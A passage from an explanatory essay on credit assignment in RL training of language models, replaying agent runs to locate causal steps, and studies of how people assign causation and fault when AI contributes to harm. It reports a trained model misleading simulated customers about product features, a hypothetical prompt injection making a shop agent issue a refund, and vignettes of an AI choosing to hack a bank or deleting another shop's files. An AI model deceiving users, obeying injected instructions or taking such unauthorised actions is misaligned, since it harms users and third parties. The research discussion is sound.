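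The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it breaks the condition in the proof. This does little harm, because it only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, here 3/4. A larger step size makes up for it, as Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the last column. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) prove in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that leave-one-out advantages equal the same numbers when divided by their own standard deviation.

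PPO and GRPO often take several training steps with one batch of answers. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated model, so the algorithms reweight each token using probability ratios, as in off-policy estimation. They stop rewarding further changes in a token's probability once its ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This makes the updates more stable but introduces some bias.

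### Bias and variance in practice

Zhou and colleagues compare the gradient from GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, with the gradient from an ideal algorithm that knows V(x). The ideal algorithm's error for a given prompt is proportional to 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. Using the group mean instead of V(x) adds an error proportional to 1/G². This added error hardly matters at the group size of 64 that DeepSeek originally used, but Zeng and colleagues report that even industrial training often uses 16 answers or fewer. With four answers and a true success rate of 50%, the group mean has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

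They reduce this error by moving each prompt's mean reward part of the way towards the batch mean. The adjustment is larger when the prompt means are noisy or the prompts are similar in difficulty. Leaving each answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient unbiased. In their experiments, this method lowered the gradient's variance and improved training.

Larger groups also leave room for fewer prompts. If a developer can generate 800 answers per step, sampling eight answers to each prompt limits the step to 100 prompts. Choi and colleagues prove that, with equally good baselines, the gradient is least noisy when every answer is to a different prompt. They confirm this by comparing one answer per prompt with eight, and find the largest difference when the prompts cover several subjects. Their method samples two answers to each prompt and predicts the baseline for each answer from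 the model's internal activations while it wrote the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer it applies to.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm maximises from the probability p of a correct answer to roughly the arcsine of √p. A question that the model gets right 1% or 99% of the time then has about five times the weight of one it gets right half the time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer this to maximising p, and Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that developers can leave out the division without losing performance.

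Another possible bias comes from groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Their advantages are all zero, so they have no effect on training. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the groups that remain. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and answers in groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no correct answer. Almost all the rest contain both right and wrong answers, and their average success rate is about 18%. The baseline in the remaining groups is therefore too high for hard problems and, for the same reason, too low for easy ones. Yang and colleagues adjusted the weights to compensate and got better results on five mathematics benchmarks.

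I doubt this biases the gradient itself. The missing groups would have contributed nothing, so leaving them out doesn't change the direction of a problem's average update. Yang and colleagues say that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. Their improvement may come from giving hard problems more weight, which could be a good idea anyway.

Critics still help on some tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO and GRPO on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and controlling a simulated humanoid. PPO with a critic clearly beat every method without one on all the tasks except pole balancing, where the researchers suspect they overtrained it. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, while a critic can evaluate each situation along the way. This difference probably matters more for an agent that works for hours than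 for a single chatbot reply (the next section discusses credit for single steps).

### The advantage as a counterfactual comparison

Comparing answers in a group avoids the problem of missing outcomes that made Ruth's case difficult, because a checker can grade all four answers to the same mathematics problem. If the outcome of interest is the grade, the leave-one-out advantage is a direct but noisy estimate of the effect of giving this answer instead of another sample from the same model.

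That alternative is a poor measure of whether an answer is good. The baseline also rises as the model improves. An answer with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of +0.2 when the model's average reward is 0.4, and −0.2 when the average is 0.8.

A bad answer can get a positive advantage if the other answers in its group are worse on average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to judge which of two solutions to a programming problem was correct. It chose the wrong one and received a reward of −1, but the group's mean reward was −1.125, so the wrong judgment had an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages. Similarly, a chatbot's dangerous medical advice would get a positive advantage if its other answers were more dangerous.

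Garg and colleagues never let the baseline fall below a fixed threshold for correctness, here zero, so the advantage in their example becomes −1. Models trained this way on programming problems solved 90.1% of mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 88.8% for models trained with GRPO. On programming problems, the figures were 87.2% and 87.8%.

The unbiasedness proof suggests that the positive advantage is less of a mistake than it looks, because a fixed baseline of zero has the same expected gradient as the leave-one-out mean. The fixed baseline makes every sampled failure less likely, but it penalizes the worst ones most, so the less bad failures still become more likely relative to the worse ones. Within a single batch, it shifts probability towards answers that the model didn't sample, which may help the model explore. Garg and colleagues' baseline is only partly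 fixed, since it switches to the group mean when that is higher. But the sign of an advantage matters much less in training than in a judgment of harm. The choice of baseline determined whether Nadia's answer was a benefit or a harm, whereas training depends on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change those differences.

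The group comparison fails more seriously when every answer is bad. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every answer in a group of failures gets an advantage of zero, just as in a group of successes. No answer makes a difference when the others do the same damage, as with the two assistants that recommended the same lethal dose to Marta. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail on all eight answers in 92% of groups.

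In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) replace the group with a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, which gives less weight to older results as the model changes. A failure on a prompt the model usually gets right then has a negative advantage, even if the model answers only once. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, their method scored 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on average. It can't help with a prompt the model always fails, because the running estimate also approaches zero. Davis and Recht argue that no version of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice every time, someone would have to supply a better answer.

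The larger difference is that advantages compare rewards, while a judgment of harm compares effects on users. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be all we care about. But the sleep chatbot's users rated the caffeine advice higher, although the bed advice was better for their sleep. Training on those ratings would make the caffeine advice more common, even with a perfect estimate of V(x).

### Scoring answers after simulated consequences

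In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to tie rewards more closely to effects. Someone who rates a shopping assistant right after a conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out. The assistant influences that prediction, so it can earn a better rating by making customers too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a simulated customer first decides what to buy. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates what happens next, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing the result.

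The researchers built three settings, in which the assistant recommended products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping setting, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product without it scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For each setting, a large language model played both the customer and the rater, and compared conversations at two shops to produce 10,000 training examples.

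A small model trained by PPO on immediate feedback learned to please and mislead its simulated customers. It told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, using a different small model trained directly on comparisons.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
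| Simulated customers: purchase score | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated both assistants almost the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have missed the difference. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the model's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

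The world model doesn't have to be very good. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, the purchase score was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that once the customer has chosen a product, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. But simulating outcomes only removes the incentive to mislead the rater. If the world model wrongly predicted that giving up caffeine would cure most people's insomnia, training would favour that advice however honestly the chatbot presented it.

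Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because a table of product features determines whether the customer gets what they wanted. No such table exists for an outcome like how well a user sleeps next month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may be too simple for consequences that unfold in several stages. No other group seems to have repeated the experiments.

Raters can also lack information about the alternatives, as one of Liang and colleagues' failed examples shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and got the racks they wanted, so the rater, who saw only the simulated result of that purchase, had no reason to complain. When Liang and colleagues tested a version that gave raters full information, satisfaction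 rose together with the purchase score. A simulator can provide that information for dishwashers because it contains all three products. For medical or financial advice, a simulator would have to predict what would have happened to the same user after a different answer.

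## Replaying agent runs to find which step mattered

An operator can often rerun a software agent, unlike the events of a user's night. If the agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and databases, the operator can restore an earlier state, change one step and let the agent continue. The operator then observes the counterfactual outcome, at least inside the sandbox.

Replaying a run is useful because an agent may take dozens of steps and get a single score at the end. Suppose a customer's message to an online shop contains a hidden instruction to ignore the agent's rules and issue a full refund. The shop's agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The log lists all four steps but doesn't show which one the shop should fix.

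### Difference rewards and COMA

Researchers who trained teams of agents faced this problem long before language models. In 1999 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) recounts how Tumer and Adrian Agogino later calculated it by running an air traffic simulator once more for each agent.

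Many simulators can't return to an earlier moment, and the extra runs take time. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, instead uses a critic that predicts the team's reward for each action an agent could take. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, with each action weighted by how likely the agent was to take it.

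The two methods also use different baselines. Suppose an agent submits a patch, and the program then passes 8 of its 10 tests. Without a patch it would have passed 5, so the difference reward is +3. The same agent writes this patch half the time and one that passes all 10 tests the other half. Its average is therefore 9, so if the predictions are accurate, its COMA credit for this patch is −1.

### Choosing one step again

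*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to look for the step that caused a failure. Everything before a given step is kept, the same model chooses that step again, and the run continues from there. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure recurs. The table applies this method to the refund, assuming that the agent falls for the trick 30% of the time and always carries out a refund once it decides to.

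| Step chosen again | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% |
| Decide to refund | 30% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Rerunning the agent from the order lookup also gives it a second chance at the decision, which is the only reason the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore takes the cause to be the latest step at which choosing again makes a detectable difference, which here is the decision.

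However, the number of reruns affects what can be detected. If the agent had a 2% chance of backing out at the third step, ten reruns would usually miss it and a thousand would find it. With a thousand reruns, the rule would move the blame from the decision to the command that carried it out.

Changing one step at a time also misleads when a failure requires two steps to go wrong, because each can look fully responsible. For such cases, Shah estimates Shapley values. In an artificial test where two of three steps jointly caused the failure, those two got shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third got about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works, but not how well it does on real agents with real tools.

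*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces the step with a correction instead of another attempt by the same agent. A language model proposes several minimal corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This method is more useful for repairs, but it can count irrelevant steps as responsible if the rest of the run is random. If a plain rerun succeeds 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten useless corrections will appear to work.

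### Replacing one message in a team

When agents communicate by text, a complete log may contain everything that the next agent reads. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this to work out how much a single message contributed to the result. Their method, C3, keeps everything before the message fixed and samples several alternative messages from the same agent. The rest of the team then finishes the task after each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives, like the leave-one-out advantage for whole answers.

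In Chen and colleagues' main test, one agent wrote a plan for solving a mathematics problem and a second wrote the solution. The researchers ranked alternative plans using four continuations of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 new continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73, so using four was nearly as good as using 16. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

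The credit also helped in training. With answers capped at 512 tokens, the pair of agents trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same credit and 69.3% for one that used a critic. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared-credit method tied at 93.4%.

Chen and colleagues call their credit exact, meaning that it differs from the true value only by sampling noise, but that noise can still obscure it. They split the continuations into two halves and ranked the first agent's messages with each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent team and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. The correlation was lower in the long chain mainly because the first message hardly affected the final answer, though the noise had also roughly doubled.

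### Removing an agent

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) remove an agent altogether. In their method, CCPO, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Solver also answers the question alone, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two answers' scores. This doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there would be no answer to score.

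CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (5 to 11 problems out of 500) for four models, compared with giving both agents the same reward. On a set of competition problems, it helped three of the models, but the fourth model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also used extra evaluations, which may account for part of any gain.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent can put the others in a situation they would never meet in normal work. If a Solver performs badly without a message from the Thinker, the Thinker gets credit for writing anything at all. More reruns don't reduce this error. It shifts the credit for every message the Thinker could write by the same amount. This doesn't change how those messages rank against each other, but it distorts comparisons between the Thinker and other agents.

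### How good are predicted counterfactuals?

Moghaddasi used replay both to train agents and to check critics. In the simulator, eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a wildfire on a grid. To calculate a crew's credit, Moghaddasi reran one step without the water or firebreak the crew added, keeping the other agents' work and the randomness in the fire's spread the same. The credit is the burning the crew prevented in that step, so it excludes any burning a firebreak prevents later.

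Agents trained on a shared reward had a burn score of 26.6%, where lower is better. Agents trained with credit from replay scored 20.9%, and those trained with credit from a COMA-style critic scored 27.0%.

Moghaddasi then replayed all 20 of an agent's possible actions to the end of the fire and compared the results with the predictions of four critics. The critics' predictions explained over 90% of the variance in the team's total reward, but their estimates of the credit for individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a difference between two predictions, so an error that is small compared with the total reward can be large compared with one action's effect on it.

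Replay works this well only when both branches have the same random events. In an earlier version of the simulator, letting the fire spread differently in the two branches made the variance of the credit 934 times as large. Almost half of the credits were negative, although fighting the fire could never increase the burning. Even with shared random events, 256 replays per action were too few to rank one agent's actions reliably over a whole fire.

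*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) runs part of the counterfactual branch and predicts the rest. It first fits a model to a batch of scored runs, usually treating the team's reward as a sum of contributions from each agent. It then keeps the earlier agents' actions fixed, samples another action from the agent in question, and has the later agents respond. The fitted model predicts the score of the resulting work without anyone testing it, which saves money when testing is expensive.

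On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced the average gap to a perfect score during training by 61% compared with a shared reward. One task accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. In 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, the two methods ended with the same score, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. In simpler simulated games with a fixed number of reward evaluations, COSAC also learned faster than C3, which used many of them on reruns. An unbiased method can therefore be the worse choice when each rerun uses a lot of resources.

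COSAC's weakness is that it models the reward as a sum of separate contributions, which can't represent interactions such as two drugs that are harmless alone and lethal together. In a game where the reward depended on whether two agents' choices matched, such a model explained 18% of the variance in new data. Adding a term for each pair of choices raised this to 64%, but the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

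### Effects that pass through other agents

Changing one agent's action also changes what the others do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the effect that passes through the other agents' actions from the effect that passes through the environment. In their simulation, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one run, the clinician accepts the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

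To split this effect, they imagine a mixed case in which the patient still gets ventilation, but the AI and the clinician later act as they would have after vasopressors. The probability of success is then 37%, which is the part of the effect that comes through their later actions. The other 45 percentage points come through the patient's condition.

Measuring each part in isolation doesn't work, because the parts may not add up to the total effect. Suppose a patient recovers only if the clinician changes the drug and the staff later adjust the dose. Either change alone has no effect, so both parts would be zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure the agents' part first and assign the rest to the environment, which in this example gets the whole effect. Measuring the environment's part first would assign the whole effect to the agents, so the split is partly a convention.

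The split could still matter for blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee a drug's effect on the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would react. Leaving out the AI's reactions would reduce the clinician's share of the blame to 73.5%.

### Responsibility after an accident

An earlier section described Du and Chen's signed records and registered duties. Their system, AUDITA, uses replay as a final check. After identifying a cause using their definition of causation, it reruns the incident without that cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance.

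They tested this on a team of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier working on school mathematics problems with some planted faults. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 |
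| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| AUDITA | 0.159 |

All of AUDITA's advantage over changing one step at a time comes from its list of duties. The correct answers also took duties into account, so the other methods were scored partly on something they don't measure. In 138 of 145 incidents, a solver had made a mistake and the aggregator had failed in its duty to catch it, so naming only one culprit could not be fully right. With the smallest model tested, the Shapley value was more accurate than AUDITA, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

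Du and Chen also simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. AUDITA made no errors in any of the five types of incident, while the language models' average error was 0.30 or more. The correct answers rest on the same theory of causation as AUDITA, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed. A more informative test used 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. AUDITA blamed nobody, while the language models named a culprit every time, although they could have answered "none".

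The advantage disappeared without replay. On 184 old logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models that only read the log.

### Where replay breaks down

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the same task, code and settings, and a log of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. A model's text history is rarely enough. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that when the log omits part of the state, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a website's server on half of the days when the site fails and waits on the others, and the site always recovers. The log would be the same whether waiting would have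 failed on the days it restarted or restarting would have failed on the days it waited. Restarting is better in the first case and worse in the second.

Randomness remains a problem even with a full log. Shah notes that hosted models' answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance, because the way a server groups requests affects rounding. AUDITA's exact replays required running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. Companies also change their models, so *NovaFabric* (2026) calls rerunning a prompt next month "a new experiment". Recorded responses can recreate the run up to the changed step, but after that the agent may send a tool a request that has no recorded answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for handling such requests.

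Some steps have effects that no operator can reverse. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for recovering from failures during training. It warns that repeating an agent's actions can duplicate their lasting effects, and its system doesn't let agents change external systems at all. If the shop reran its agent on the real payment system, the agent could refund the customer again. The shop can use a fake payment system instead, but then it learns only what the agent does with the fake one.

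Replay can also take too much time. Rerunning a 100-step task 16 times from each step would require 1,600 partial runs. If the task takes a day and the average rerun covers half of it, that is 800 days of agent time. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *CASI* when dividing credit among five search queries that jointly selected advertisements. Rerunning the advertising auction for all 31 combinations of queries took too much computation during training, so they used a fixed model to predict the results. The resulting credit shares were only slightly closer to those from replayed auctions than the shares from scoring each query alone.

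People are the hardest part of a run to replay. Suppose a manager had approved the shop's refund before the agent issued it. A rerun could reuse her approval, but that assumes she would have approved whatever the agent proposed instead. It could also replace her with a model, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did with their clinician, but then her decision in the rerun is a prediction. Asking the manager herself wouldn't recreate the original decision either, because she now knows how it turned out.

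## Whom people hold to be the cause

When an AI system and several people all contribute to a harm, juries and the public usually have to decide who caused it without being able to replay the events. They rely on their ordinary sense of what a cause is, which doesn't always follow the but-for test. Psychologists study that sense with vignettes, short invented stories whose details vary between groups of readers. Because the researchers make up the facts, they can find out which ones change people's judgments. They can't use this method to find out what caused a real harm. In a real dispute, the parties would argue about facts that a vignette takes as given, such as whether the AI chose by itself to break the law.

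### The bank-hacking story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about Henry Brown, who asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs several methods and decides to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen what happened. On the same scale, they estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. A low answer to this counterfactual question means the participant thought the contribution made a large difference.

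In the first study, 50 people rated the AI 80.4 on average for causality and Henry 42.2. Their average blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Henry. People disagreed widely about how much Henry was a cause, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so the average of 42 doesn't mean that most jurors would rate him near the middle.

A second study varied how much the AI decided, with just over 50 people reading each version. In one version, Henry tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. Another uses the original request. In the last, Henry only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence. A third study swapped the roles, so the AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking. The table rounds the averages to whole numbers.

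| Version | Causality: Henry | Causality: AI | Losses likely without Henry? | Losses likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| AI orders the hack, Henry carries it out | 84 | 56 | 29 | 31 |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 23 | 46 |

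People rated Henry as more of a cause than the AI when he ordered the hack. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means did not significantly change any rating. Oddly, Henry still scored 48 when he had asked for nothing. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because asking people to rate someone suggests that he was involved.

### Where causes and counterfactuals come apart

If people judged causes only by what would have happened otherwise, they would give a party a higher causality rating when they thought the losses would have been less likely without that party. Their ratings fit this pattern when the AI chooses to hack. But when Henry orders the hack, people rate him 20 points higher than the AI for causality, even though they think the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI.

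The same gap appears when Henry and the AI swap roles. In the role of asking for money, Henry scored 51 for causality and the AI 27. In the role of choosing to hack, Henry scored 93 and the AI 80. The counterfactual answers for each role hardly changed, with no significant differences. People apparently thought that a human and an AI in the same role made the same difference to the outcome, but that the human was more of a cause.

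The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. Carro and Lagnado recruited the readers of the swapped stories separately, and they were about seven years older on average than the readers of the originals. The swap also produced a stranger story, in which an AI wants to fund its own political campaign. Neither problem affects comparisons within a single story, such as comparing Henry with the AI when Henry orders the hack.

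### Closeness, intention and broken rules

Earlier experiments without AI found that people tend to pick the contributor closest to the outcome. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) describes a case in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica. Ben does so, and she dies. Ninety British participants rated Ben at 89.9 for causal responsibility and Adam at 75.0. In another version, Veronica survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall that the injury caused. Both men's ratings were lower in this version, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

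An AI that follows Henry's order to hack the bank is in Ben's position, but people rate it below the person who gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less able to refuse. This is plausible, since a fifth of participants' explanations in the first study mentioned autonomy. Their suggestion also explains why a human who hacks on an AI's orders gets the higher rating, as Ben did. But the researchers didn't measure how much control people thought Henry had over the AI, and people may judge an assault differently from a theft.

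People's judgments also depend on intention. When Cheung and colleagues varied what each man wanted, people rated Adam less severely only if he hadn't meant Veronica to die, whatever Ben intended. Henry's rating likewise falls from 82 to 51 when he asks for money without mentioning the bank. But a vague request for money also breaks no rule, so the two versions of Henry's story differ in both his intention and his wrongdoing.

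*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment about Alice and Zoe, who work for a company whose central computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Nobody knows this. When both women log in at nine o'clock, 81.5% of readers say that both caused the email. Other readers learn that only Alice may log in during the mornings, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. Of these readers, 80.4% say that Zoe alone caused it. In both versions, Zoe didn't intend the email, and each login passes the but-for test because the computer would have sent nothing if either woman had not logged in.

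Breaking the rule also mattered more to readers than logging in last. When the women logged in one after the other and neither broke a rule, 44% of readers named only the later one and 40% named both. When Zoe broke the rule and logged in first, 63% still named only her.

Psychologists disagree about why moral judgments affect causal ones. One theory is that people look for whatever was abnormal, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations, and a broken rule is abnormal. Another, Mark Alicke's culpable control model, is that people want to blame someone and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Reuter and colleagues found a result that fits neither theory. When the logins deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, the share of readers who said that neither woman was the cause rose from 11% to 43%. The first theory implies that the badness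 of the outcome shouldn't matter, and the second predicts that people would exaggerate the women's role, not play it down.

Reuter and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to say someone caused a bad outcome she couldn't have foreseen because they don't want to hold her responsible for it. The researchers didn't ask participants about responsibility, so this remains a guess. If it is right, jurors asked who caused a harm may partly be judging who should be held responsible for it. The bank-hacking ratings don't rule this out, since the same people rated both cause and blame, and the two ratings usually rose and fell together.

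### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the version where Henry only asks for money, the developer hadn't tested the AI properly, and Henry left it unsupervised while he shopped for groceries.

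| | Henry orders the hack: causality | Losses likely without them? | Henry asks for money: causality | Losses likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 86 | 59 | 38 | 57 |
| AI | 54 | 24 | 73 | 19 |
| Developer | 78 | 29 | 82 | 28 |

The developer was far from the hack and didn't intend it, but scored about as high as Henry did in one version and as the AI did in the other. This fits the finding that a broken rule can outweigh distance. It also counts against the worry that people will stop holding companies responsible once an AI starts making its own decisions.

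Most surprisingly, people rate Henry highest for causality when he orders the hack, but also think the losses would have been more likely than not without him. Their answer to the counterfactual question was 59, compared with 24 in the story without a developer. Perhaps readers who learned that a company had released a dangerous AI to millions of people thought someone else would have given the same order.

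If so, we might expect them to hold Henry less responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. People held a builder less responsible for the finished ship the more easily another villager could have replaced that builder. But building a ship isn't wrong. Being replaceable may count for much less when someone orders a crime. Ordinary judgment would then agree with the courts that refuse to excuse one wrongdoer just because another would have done the same damage.

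The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the hack and a tool that carries it out. When Henry ordered the hack, this description had little effect on people's judgments. When he only asked for money, people rated the tool 78 for causality, the language model 69 and Henry 25, about half his rating in the second study. They still didn't think he had made less of a difference, since they put the likelihood of the losses without him at 31, compared with 41 in the second study.

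Henry's request had not changed, and most AI agents already combine a model with tools. A lawyer defending a user would therefore have a reason to describe the AI in as much detail as possible. The comparison is again between separately recruited groups, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 51 to 25.

### Dividing fault when the AI can't bear any

Jurors who divide fault assign shares of it instead of rating each party separately. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in stories where an AI system played a part in a $100,000 loss. The researchers first taught them that conduct counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then read two of four stories and divided the fault among the victim, the user,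 the AI, and the deployer (the company that had built and released the AI). In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and the AI frees up space by deleting files that belong to a shop on the same server.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story, and 25% of all the divisions included a share for it. The figure was 37% for the deleted files but under 10% for a story in which the AI's diet plan was harmless and came with a warning. This is much less blame than the AI received for hacking the bank, but the studies differ. These jurors had to take any fault they gave the AI from somebody else, they had just learned a legal definition of fault, and none of the AI systems set out to commit a crime.

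Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given the same answers about a leaked manuscript now disagreed.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
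| Juror C, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A transferred the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B increased the other parties' shares in proportion. Juror C gave the deployer less fault than before, even though the AI's share now had to be divided among the others. If a court deducts the victim's share from the damages, the victim receives $90,000 under Juror A's division and $75,000 under Juror C's.

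How often fault moved from the AI to the victim or the user depends on the baseline. If the baseline gives the deployer the AI's whole share, as Juror A did, fault moved in 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI. If the baseline is Juror B's proportional increase, the figure is 27%. Using Juror A's baseline means assuming that a company should answer for everything its AI does, a position Nguyen and colleagues discuss without endorsing.

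Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because a juror who split the AI's 15 points equally, adding five to each party, would count as having moved fault to the victim. No group divided the fault a second time without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds.

What people thought each party should have done predicted their answers fairly well. The researchers compared pairs of parties that a juror thought had contributed to the harm unintentionally. When one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of the second divisions, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random.

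Some jurors learned of legal rules under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim was paid in full, or at all. Only 10 of their 258 divisions of fault crossed a threshold that mattered under those rules, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had learned gradual rules. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the user to believe his data would be safe, which the story never mentioned. In a real trial, the company could have disputed that assumption, and the juror would have had to defend it to the rest of the jury.

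## Court cases and the user's own choices

Real jurors may soon have to do what Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. Since October 2024, families have sued AI companies over suicides, a murder and two mass shootings. In each case, someone made a decision between the chatbot's messages and the death, and much of the legal argument is about whether that decision relieves the company of responsibility. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's answers caused anyone's death.

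### Factual and proximate cause

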